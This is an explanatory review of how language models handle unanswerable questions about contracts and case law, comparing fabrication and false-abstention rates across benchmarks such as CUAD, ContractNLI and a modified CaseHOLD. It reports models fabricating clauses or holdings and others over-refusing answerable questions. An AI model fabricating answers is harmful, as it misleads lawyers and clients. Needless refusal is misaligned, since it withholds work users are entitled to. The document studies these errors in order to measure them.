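# Unanswerable questions about legal documents: fabricated answers, abstention and the effect of reinforcement learning

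## What an unanswerable question is and how errors on it are counted

Lawyers and companies use large language models to answer questions about contracts and other legal documents. Some of these questions are unanswerable because the document doesn't contain the answer. For example, a customer might ask how high the cap on the supplier's liability is in a software services agreement that has no such cap. A liability cap is a clause that limits how much one party can owe the other when something goes wrong. A model that replies "The agreement does not set a cap" abstains, meaning it declines to give an amount. A model that replies "Section 9.2 limits liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months" fabricates an answer. Caps of that kind are common in such agreements, so a customer who doesn't check Section 9.2 has little reason to doubt the reply.

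An unanswerable question is one whose answer is not in the document or passages that the model received. If the parties agreed on a cap in a side letter that the model never received, a question about the amount of the cap is still unanswerable. Wording also matters, because when an agreement contains no cap, "What is the cap?" is unanswerable but "Is there a cap?" can be answered "no."

### Why the text may hold no answer

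The question in the example is unanswerable because the agreement states no cap. Other questions are unanswerable for other reasons, and a good reply depends on the reason.

Researchers call the setting full context when the model's input includes the whole contract. Many legal products instead run a search and give the model only a handful of passages, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the cap is in Section 14 and the search returns Sections 2, 9 and 11, the model doesn't receive the answer even though the contract contains it. The right reply is that these passages show no cap, which is a weaker claim than saying the contract has none.

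A customer might also ask when the cap rises to $2 million, although the contract never raises it. A useful reply corrects this false premise, but a grader that looks only for "I don't know" would misclassify the correction. The benchmark *DeclineCraft* (2026), a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, counts such corrections separately from plain admissions of not knowing. Corrections made up 32.4% of responses to its unanswerable questions when the models had no retrieved text, and 13.8% after a single search.

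Ambiguous text is a separate case. If one schedule caps liability at £100,000 and another at £500,000, and the customer does not say which services the question concerns, any single figure is a guess. The model would do better to give both figures or ask which services the customer means.

A real question can also be only partly answerable. For example, a customer may ask for the notice period and the termination fee when the contract sets only a notice period. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests such questions, where a model should answer one part and abstain on another. The earlier benchmarks it reviews score one answer per question, so they cannot give partial credit.

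### Silence as a legal finding

In contract review, a lawyer often wants to know that the text does not say something, though this is a disappointing result in most other uses of a language model. If an agreement has no liability cap, for example, it does not limit what the supplier may owe. *Questions about Contracts* (Roegiest, Chitta and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial landlord worried about new environmental legislation. The landlord's lawyer may begin by looking for leases that have no environmental indemnity, the clause that protects a party from losses caused by contamination.

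A false "not in the contract" also does harm. A lawyer who is wrongly told that a lease has no indemnity may spend money renegotiating a protection the client already has, or may never read the clause that decides who pays. Roegiest and colleagues, at the Toronto company Zuva, found a related error when they asked four models whether a non-solicitation clause (a promise not to poach staff or customers) had a geographical limit. Their prompts allowed the reply "Unable to determine". GPT-4 chose correctly 92.9% of the time when the options were a bare yes and no, but only 59.8% of the time when the options were written as full sentences, because it replied "Unable to determine" for many clauses. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model for which they had tuned the prompts, fell only from 96.5% to 93.9%. Both models are old now, but the size of GPT-4's drop shows how much a false-abstention rate can depend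 on the wording of the test.

The text in a model's input contains no cap both when the agreement has none and when the search failed to find it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that absence justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete and its scope covers the scope of the question. Applied to the cap, this means that the full agreement can support "this agreement has no cap", but five retrieved passages cannot. A complete master agreement without its amendments does not support "there is no cap between these parties", since an amendment may have added one.

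Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. The examples in each pair share a question and observed facts and differ only in how complete the evidence is. The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" cases in which the model says no, and the under-closure rate is the share of justified "no" cases in which it says unknown. Models from three families often treated incomplete evidence as complete when the text only implied that it was incomplete. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. The synthetic set includes legal and policy rules, but the real documents in the study are conference proceedings and drug labels, so applying the findings to contracts is an extrapolation.

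### Counting the errors

Once someone has labelled each question as answerable or not, every reply falls into one of four cells.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Right or wrong answer | False abstention |
| **Unanswerable question** | Fabrication | Correct abstention |

Three figures summarise the table:

- Fabrication rate = fabrications ÷ all unanswerable questions
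- False-abstention rate = false abstentions ÷ all answerable questions
- Accuracy = (right answers + correct abstentions) ÷ all questions

Accuracy depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in a test, so changing the mix can reverse the ranking of two systems. For example, a test might have 100 questions about contracts, 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable. System A answers every question, while System B abstains on some.

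| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 8 | 4 |
| False abstentions | 0 | 16 |
| Fabrications | 20 | 4 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 | 16 |
| **Fabrication rate** | 100% | 20% |
| **False-abstention rate** | 0% | 20% |
| **Accuracy** | 72% | 76% |

B leads by four points. If only 5% of questions in daily use are unanswerable and each system behaves as before, A leads by ten points instead. A gets 90% of the answerable questions right, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. B gets 75% of the answerable questions right and abstains correctly on 80% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 75%. The two systems are equally accurate when about 16% of the questions are unanswerable.

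Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. At the 5% mix, A still gives 14.5 wrong or invented answers per hundred questions, while B gives fewer than six. If each of those answers harms the user more than about 1.2 right answers help, B is ahead again. So a law firm that checks every citation would reasonably choose a different system from a tenant who checks nothing.

The fabrication rate and the false-abstention rate do not depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, but either one alone is easy to game. A program that always abstains, for example, never fabricates. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which compares ways of searching a document, two of the systems fabricated nothing on five unanswerable questions. One of them, a plain keyword search, never declined an answerable question, while the other declined eight. Five questions are far too few to rank the systems, but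 on fabrication rate alone the two would have looked equal. Instructing a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction brought the fabrication rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to 0% on a 50-item test, but both models then declined 10% of the answerable items.

Studies name these measures inconsistently, so readers who compare them have to check the definitions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the "abstention rate" as the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, which is 80% for system B. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses the same name for the share of all questions on which the model abstains, rightly or wrongly, which is 32% for B. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets, calls the first measure "abstention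 recall". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, also lists abstention precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were correct. Precision has the same weakness as accuracy, since B's precision is 50% in the test above but would drop to 17% at the 5% mix.

### How researchers make unanswerable questions

The test took its familiar form in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, an extension of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The first version paired Wikipedia paragraphs with questions whose answers always appeared in the paragraph, so a model could do well by picking whichever words looked most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that could not be answered from the paragraphs.

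Paid crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Contracts contain many plausible wrong answers of this kind. An agreement without a liability cap, for instance, may still state an insurance minimum or a total fee.

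Abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1, and any other response scores 0. The best system of the time reached 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, against 89.5 for people. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer. The systems estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when it exceeded a threshold, which the researchers tuned on separate data. Lowering such a threshold increases both correct and false abstentions.

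Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried making the questions automatically. When they paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, the best system scored 83.0. When they edited questions by rule, swapping names, numbers and antonyms, it scored 89.6. The best score on the development set of human-written questions was 67.6. A low fabrication rate on automatically made questions may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on harder ones. The researchers also inspected 100 human-written questions that were supposed to be unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. If that share holds throughout, a reader that made no mistakes would still be counted as fabricating answers to about 7% of these questions.

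Questions written to trick a model may also differ from those that people ask unprompted. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) notes that models had by then passed human scores on SQuAD 2.0 but still struggled with naturally occurring unanswerable questions. PrivacyQA is the closest early source of such questions for legal text. To build it, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (*Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, 2019) showed crowdworkers the app-store pages of 35 mobile apps, without the privacy policies, and collected 1,750 questions. Seven experts with legal training then looked for answers in the policies and found none for about a quarter of the test questions.

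In a sample of 100 questions, the experts disagreed on 26 about where the answer was or whether there was one. When asked who may use a certain app, most of them declined to answer, while the rest pointed to a sentence that bars children under 13. Whether a question is answerable is partly a matter of legal judgment, and a benchmark that records one label per question does not show this.

A second source of unanswerable questions is documents that already lack a clause, so nobody has to create the gap artificially. In the contract dataset CUAD, for example, a lawyer goes through each contract with a checklist and records what is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes ContractNLI as a task of deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not address it.

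The remaining method starts from a question with a known answer and removes the evidence. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) does this crudely, by giving the model five irrelevant documents to imitate a failed search. This takes little work and guarantees that the question makes sense. But, as Rajpurkar and colleagues found in 2018, irrelevant text gives a model little reason to attempt an answer.

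### Refusing well and answering well

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) removes evidence more subtly. It starts from 100 questions that every leading model tested had answered correctly from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage, following 176 instructions that introduce six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion where the text has only facts. Each flaw comes in three strengths. At the lowest strength, a competent reader should still answer. At the other two, the model should refuse and name the flaw. Four models checked each item, and all four had to approve it. A human expert then checked 180 finished items and accepted 93.1% of them. The final set has 1,600 items, and a companion set of 1,506 gives the model ten passages instead of one.

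Muhamed and colleagues call the fabrication rate the missed refusal rate and the false-abstention rate the false refusal rate. On the single-passage set, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Those answerable questions contain mild flaws by design, so the false refusal rate would probably be lower on clean documents. Across models, the two error rates were negatively correlated (−0.78).

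On average, the models answered 11.5% of the questions when the crucial fact was missing from a single passage, and 56.9% when it was missing from a set of ten. This is the most telling result for contracts because a long agreement, with its many clauses on neighbouring subjects, looks more like the ten passages than the one, though the study did not test contracts. The ten-passage items were also of somewhat lower quality, and the expert rejected 13.3% of those with missing information.

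A model that answers better does not necessarily refuse better. In the Qwen family, answer accuracy rose from 13.0% at 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to 56.1% at 7 billion, while refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. In Llama 3.1, refusal accuracy tripled between 8 and 70 billion parameters while answer accuracy fell slightly. Refusal accuracy is a strict measure here because the model must also name the right flaw, but the two abilities still do not rise together, so a buyer cannot infer a model's fabrication rate from its general test scores. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason at greater length before replying improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual scores are out of date.

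Many of these figures come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, often against a reference answer. Researchers use one because a model can decline to answer in many different phrasings. *AbstentionBench* uses a small Llama model as its judge, and *TIAR* (2026) reports that this judge agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4, as a judge of chat answers, agreed with people more than 80% of the time but was biased by the order and length of the answers. With such a judge, a gap of two or three points between systems means little unless people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

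Training can change how often a model abstains. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, which can include abstentions. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one. Muhamed and colleagues compared the two methods on four sizes of the OLMo-2 model. Refusal accuracy was 2.8 points higher on average with DPO than with SFT, with most of the gain at one size, and answer accuracy was 10.2 points higher.

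Their comparison leaves out reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. GRPO is one RL method. The effect of RL on abstention depends on how abstentions are scored. If the score were plain accuracy, training would favour system A's habits over system B's whenever fewer than about 16% of the training questions were unanswerable.

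## Contract review tests that record missing clauses

Two public datasets let researchers measure both error rates on real contracts, because the annotators recorded what each contract lacks as well as what it contains. One, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), pairs 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator with a checklist of 41 clause categories, such as governing law, liability caps and audit rights. Dozens of legal experts made more than 13,000 annotations for the dataset (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *CUAD*, 2021). For each category, they highlighted the words of any matching clause and left the label empty if the contract had none.

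CUAD's test portion has 4,128 questions about 102 contracts. About 70% of the questions have an empty label, so a program that always replied "no such clause" would be about 70% accurate.

The other dataset, *ContractNLI* (2021), has 607 non-disclosure agreements and 17 fixed statements, such as "Receiving Party shall not solicit some of Disclosing Party's representatives." Each statement is labelled for each agreement as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned, so an agreement that forbids copying gets a different label from one that never discusses it. The test portion has 2,091 labels on 123 agreements: 968 entailed, 220 contradicted and 903 (43%) not mentioned.

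Some later benchmarks lose this distinction. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, turns ContractNLI into a choice between "supported" and "unsupported" for a short excerpt. Its unsupported examples mix contradictions with random excerpts that belong to other statements. A good score on this task does not show that a model can tell when a whole agreement does not address a point. Random excerpts are probably easier to reject, since Rajpurkar and colleagues found that systems did better on questions paired with the wrong paragraph than on unanswerable questions written by people.

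An empty label in CUAD can mean either that a question is unanswerable ("What is the renewal term?") or that the right answer is "no" ("Is there a liability cap?"). A model can also fabricate an answer on CUAD without making up text. For example, when a contract has no liability cap, a model can copy a real sentence that excludes liability for lost profits and present it as a cap.

CUAD's labels also have faults. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left CUAD out partly because some categories mix short and long annotations. The parties to a contract, for instance, are sometimes labeled with only a company name and sometimes with a longer passage. As in SQuAD 2.0, if the annotators overlooked an answer, a model that correctly gives it is scored as having fabricated it.

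### A test that reports one of the two errors

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four proprietary and 15 open models on CUAD's test portion in August 2025. The 15 open models include five Qwen3 models counted twice, once with "thinking" mode on and once with it off. Every model received the whole contract and a question, with instructions to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "No related clause."

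The researchers measured "laziness", the rate at which a model gives that reply although the contract has a relevant clause. They describe it as a share of test cases, but the figures make sense only as a share of the answerable questions, which makes it the false-abstention rate. As a share of all test cases, laziness could not exceed the share of questions that have a clause. One model's score of 30.6% is slightly more than that, even though the model found many of the clauses.

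Liu and colleagues give no rate for the opposite error. It affects only two combined scores, F1 and F2. Here F1 averages precision (the share of returned clauses that are right) and recall (the share of existing clauses that the model finds), while F2 gives more weight to recall. Together the two scores determine precision *P* and recall *R*, and from these a reader can estimate the fabrication rate:

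- 3/*R* = 5/F2 − 2/F1
- 1/*P* = 2/F1 − 1/*R*
- Fabrication rate ≈ *R* × (1/*P* − 1) × 30/70

The last factor is the ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions. GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.641 and F2 of 0.672 imply a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.60, which give a fabrication rate of about 20%. This assumes that the researchers pooled all questions before computing the scores.

| Model | False "no related clause" (Liu and colleagues) | Estimated fabrication rate |
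|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 11.0% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed to 4 bits (AWQ) | 30.6% | 6% |

Gemma 3 4B, the model with the perfect laziness score, returned text for roughly 85% of the questions that had no matching clause, the worst result in the table on that measure. Liu and colleagues call its laziness score of zero "an impressive result" for a small model.

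The same trade-off appears within a single model. Turning on thinking cut Qwen3 8B's false abstentions by more than half but more than doubled its estimated fabrications. Liu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning open models against laziness, but given these figures, training against laziness alone could easily produce another model that, like Gemma 3 4B, often fabricates answers.

### Both rates on the same contracts

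*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured both errors on all 510 CUAD contracts. Four models each read every contract in full and filled in a form with 41 entries, one per clause category, marking each clause as absent, or as present with its text. Each model did this three times, which gave 249,252 decisions in total, excluding a few that failed.

| Model | Fabrication rate | False-abstention rate | Accuracy on presence |
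|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 89.0% |

The less often a model fabricates a clause, the more often it misses one, and this holds across all four models. Llama has the highest accuracy only because about two-thirds of the labels are empty. If half the clauses were present and the error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would be about 87%, the lowest of the four.

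Llama's caution leads it to miss many of the clauses that Yadav and Gurugubelli call numeric, which are liability caps, liquidated damages, minimum purchase commitments, volume restrictions and price restrictions. When a contract contains a numeric clause, Llama reports it as absent 52.8% of the time. When Llama finds one, the grader marks the extracted text as wrong in 74.3% of cases. Out of 100 numeric clauses, Llama thus misses about 53, gets the content of 35 wrong and extracts 12 correctly. A buyer who looked only at the fabrication rate would choose Llama as the safest of the four models, even though it fails to report about half of numeric clauses.

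### The newest models on statements that a contract does not mention

The newest models in these CUAD error rates are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which later releases have overtaken. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has more recent results for ContractNLI. It tested ten models, including 2026 flagships, on the dataset's 123 test agreements. Each model read the whole agreement and labelled all 17 statements in one reply. If a model labels a statement as entailed or contradicted when the agreement doesn't mention it, the model has fabricated a position for the parties.

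| Model | Accuracy | Fabrication rate on "not mentioned" | Entailed statements found | Contradicted statements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 19.6% | 90.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 20.6% | 91.7% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 22.2% | 91.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 22.6% | 90.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 29.0% | 93.6% | 74.5% |
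| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 29.6% | 91.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 35.1% | 93.3% | 73.6% |

The table leaves out two small Qwen models and Jev. Jev chooses among fixed options instead of writing text, and it fabricated answers in 32.8% of the silent cases.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 are less than a point apart in accuracy, but they make different errors. Astra wrongly found a position in 262 of the 903 cases where the contract was silent, compared with 177 for Sonnet. However, Astra recognised about three-quarters of the contradictions, while Sonnet recognised little more than half. Sonnet may have labelled some of the contradictions it missed "not mentioned", which would be false abstentions, and others "entailed". Either way, a client who wants to know whether an agreement forbids something might prefer Astra, despite its higher fabrication rate.

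These fabrication rates are higher than most of those on CUAD. The comparison is loose because the datasets, prompts and models all differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that the 17 statements concern closely related subjects. For example, a non-disclosure agreement with no clause on making copies may still require the recipient to return "all copies". Some lawyers would accept the inference that copying is allowed, but the benchmark may count it as an error. In a follow-up on 93 agreements, the statement that the recipient may make copies was among the hardest for all four models that Zhang and colleagues retested, with accuracy between 22% and 56%. It came up in only six agreements, so the exact figures mean little.

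The way the statements are presented also affects which errors a model makes. In a preliminary experiment on 30 other agreements, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the 17 statements either together or one at a time. When given them one at a time, the model recognised more of the cases where the agreement was silent (124 of 182, up from 106) but fewer of the entailed statements (237 of 280, down from 261). Overall, it gained only one correct answer, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

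### Errors inside clauses that do exist

A model can find the right clause and still report it wrongly. Yadav and Gurugubelli state in their abstract that legal AI systems hallucinate at a rate of about 52%. This figure is the share of correctly detected clauses whose extracted text an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found to conflict with the CUAD annotation. The fabrication rate is a separate measure, and for the same four models it is between 7.7% and 19.1%.

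The content errors depend heavily on the type of clause.

| Type of clause | CUAD categories | Share of detected clauses with wrong content, across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric (liability caps, minimum orders) | 5 | 66.8–74.3% |
| Obligations and entitlements (non-competes, licences) | 27 | 64.8–73.6% |
| Factual (parties, governing law) | 3 | 36.0–46.9% |
| Temporal (dates, notice periods) | 6 | 29.0–35.1% |

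Every model did worse on numeric clauses and obligations than on factual ones, and best on temporal ones. The reason is fairly clear for obligations, which can have conditions, exceptions and a limited scope. A model that omits any of these gets the clause wrong, whereas a date is usually a single value to copy. For numeric clauses, Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that models replace the contract's figure with a typical one from their training, such as a $5 million cap. This is possible, but they ran no experiment to separate this cause from others.

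They also measured whether each model tended to add conditions or omit them, by subtracting the share of content errors that left out a condition from the share that added one. GPT-5.2 scores +16 points, so it adds conditions more often than it omits them. Qwen3 32B (−20) and Llama 3.3 70B (−19) omit them more often, and Gemini 3 Flash is close to balanced at −2. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B have almost the same overall rate of content errors, 51.8% and 52.1%, but a reviewer would need to check them for opposite faults. An omitted condition, such as "within 50 miles" in a non-compete clause, is easier to miss than an added one, which the reviewer can see in the output and look for in the contract.

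The balance covers only some of the errors, because in 62% to 71% of cases the judge attributed the error to scope and gave no direction. It also does not cover clauses that a model invents, which count towards the fabrication rate.

Some of the conditions that GPT-5.2 "invents" may actually be in the contracts, so the 52% figure may be too high. The judge's prompt contained the model's extraction and the CUAD annotation, but not the contract. The extraction prompt asked for every exception, condition and cross-reference. If a model copied a genuine exception that the annotator had not highlighted, the judge could only treat it as an addition. Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge that nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with those of lawyers.

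### Repeated questions, debate and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. Zhang and colleagues simulated this on the 93 agreements, using twelve recorded answers per statement from each of four models. Taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from chance. Voting can't correct an error that a model makes every time. The four models made 42 such errors between them, and in 28 of these the correct label was "not mentioned". A lawyer who gets the same answer three times has therefore learned little about whether the agreement contains the clause in question.

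Yadav and Gurugubelli tried a more elaborate check on 120 of the CUAD contracts. Their base model was Gemma 4 26B, an open model that uses about 4 billion of its parameters at a time. After a first extraction, the same model takes on six roles:

1. A Skeptic questions each extraction with prompts suited to the type of clause. For a number, it asks whether the contract states that exact value.
2. A Supporter may defend the extraction only with verbatim quotations.
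3. If the Skeptic finds that the extraction took the wrong clause, a Re-extractor reads the contract again.
4. An Arbiter settles disagreements that remain after two rounds.
5. A Verifier searches the contract independently.
6. A Judge makes the final decision under two rules. It can add a clause only if the Verifier confirms it and the debate ended in agreement, and it can't delete a clause that the Verifier has confirmed.

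The procedure cut the number of fabricated clauses from 524 to 287. The fabrication rate fell from 15.4% to 8.4%, and the false-abstention rate also fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, so the procedure did not just trade one error for the other. The number of clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. On a second reading, this model seems able to check whether a clause exists but not to correct its own account of what the clause provides. Fabrication fell most for obligations, by 8.2 points, and by only 3.6 points for numeric clauses, although the procedure was designed for both.

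The experiment does not show which part of the procedure helped. The Skeptic and the Supporter ended in agreement 99.94% of the time, so the Arbiter had very few disagreements to settle, and the Verifier's second search or the two rules may account for most of the gain. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not compare the procedure with a generic debate or a simple second check. They also designed the Skeptic's questions after studying errors on all 510 contracts, including the 120 in this test, and ran the experiment only once, with one base model.

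Another option is fine-tuning, which Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) test in *A Few Good Clauses*. They report that Olava Extract, a contract model, produced "fewer hallucinated answers" than five frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They work for Onit, the legal software company that makes Olava Extract. Onit trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. A frontier model wrote the training labels, a panel of LLM judges filtered them, and Olava Extract was trained on the 89,517 labels that passed. If the judges missed a clause that the frontier model had invented, Olava Extract was trained to invent it too.

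For the test, lawyers annotated 24 contracts for 26 fields, such as the payment term and the limits on liability, producing 508 labels. Olava Extract had a precision of 0.812, against 0.783 for the best frontier model and 0.686 for GPT-5.4. The claim about hallucination rests on these figures. But precision falls both when a model fills in a field that should be empty and when it fills in a field with the wrong answer. Lincoln and colleagues do not state how they scored empty fields and report no fabrication rate. GPT-5.4 had higher recall than Olava Extract (0.902 against 0.874), so it probably filled in more fields. Olava Extract may well fabricate less, but the published scores are not enough to establish this.

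This was also a weak test of missing clauses because Onit drew its contracts from a pool in which a preliminary search had already found at least 22 of the 26 fields. Olava Extract's overall lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is small, with an F1 of 0.842 against 0.820. These scores come from a single run on 24 contracts and have no confidence intervals.

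## Case citations with the correct holding removed

A court's holding is the legal rule on which it decided a case, and lawyers cite earlier cases for their holdings. *Commit or Abstain?*, which M. Mikail Demir of the University at Albany published in October 2026, cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Demir tested how often models make this kind of error when none of the holdings they can choose from is correct.

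The test uses CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset that Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) introduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?* American judges often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses that begins "holding that" and gives the cited court's decision. Zheng and colleagues removed such notes from 53,137 passages, and the model has to choose the missing note from five options. One passage, about whether unauthorised use of the restaurant name Del Monico's would confuse consumers, cites a dispute over the CommScope trademark. In the correct note, the plaintiff had a claim because it alleged that the defendant had deliberately registered a confusingly similar company name. One of the wrong notes concerns a government that failed to buy insurance.

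The wrong notes are real holdings from other cases. A program selects the ones that share the most distinctive words with the correct note. It leaves out any that score above 0.75 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, since near-duplicates would make the question impossible. A law student got 94% of the questions right.

### Replacing the correct holding

Every question in the original dataset has a correct answer. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is the one the court cited the case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, chosen at random, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another item, which made the sixth option correct. The other 3,644 items kept their correct holding. The replacements were about as similar to the removed holdings as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options are (0.28 on average, against 0.30).

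In one altered item, a court declines to introduce a remedy that "in hindsight appears better for the appellant". All five holdings offered as answers mention remedies, but none is correct. All six generative models chose the holding that had replaced the correct one.

Picking a real holding when none applies counts as a fabrication, and Demir calls the fabrication rate the "wrong-pick rate". Each reply is a single option, so the scores don't depend on an LLM judge.

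| Model | Type | Fabrication rate | False-abstention rate | Accuracy | Wrong citations, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% | 19% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% | 35% |
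| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% | 34% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% | 48% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. It counts every wrong holding that a model picked, including those it picked when the correct holding was available.

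Jev has the lowest fabrication rate, but it abstains on about a quarter of the items that have a correct holding, six times as often as Gemini. It gives almost the same total number of wrong citations as Gemini because it picks the wrong holding more often when the correct one is present (about 13% of those items, compared with 10% for Gemini). At these error rates, Jev would be more accurate than Gemini only if the correct holding were missing from more than three-quarters of the items.

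Demir tested cheaper models, such as GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-6 Astra, and ran the generative ones at the lowest reasoning setting above none (GPT-4o-mini has no such setting), so these are not the error rates of frontier models. The prompt may also have affected the results. The question is which holding the court gave, which implies that the list contains it, and the required format leaves no room for a comment expressing doubt. On the other hand, the sixth option makes it explicit that the model may abstain, which a lawyer's question in a chat window usually doesn't do.

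The step from case law to contracts is even larger, because a question about a contract seldom comes with five candidate answers. The model has to find the relevant clause itself or establish that there isn't one. The test also covers only one way a usable authority can be missing. Demir points out that a later court can also have overruled the case, or the case can come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist.

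Models may also remember published cases, which they can't do with a private contract. When Demir showed Gemini only the citation, without the surrounding passage, it picked the correct holding 74.4% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. But when Demir replaced the real names and citations in 406 passages with fictitious ones, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points across the ten models, so they mostly don't need to recognise the case. Demir ran this check only on items that had a correct holding, and memory may matter more for noticing that the holding is missing.

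### Models that return probabilities

Jev is the first product of the company TypeSafe, which released it in September 2026. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model", but Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the term decision model. A user sends Jev a text with one or more questions, which can ask for a yes or no, a choice from a list or a score on a scale. Jev returns only numbers. For a CaseHOLD item, it might return these probabilities:

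| A | B | C | D | E | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The most probable option, A, then counts as the model's answer.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in that Jev writes no text, so it can't make up a case or a quotation. It can still choose a wrong option, as Tom's Hardware notes in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. In Demir's test, it did so on about 500 of the 1,670 items without a correct holding.

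Almeida calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD) and says it optimises for "epistemically honest probabilities". A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if it gives many answers a probability of 0.45, about 45% of them are correct.

One way to train for calibration is to score the model with a proper scoring rule. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) defines a scoring rule as proper when a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. A common example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the reported probability of yes and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better.

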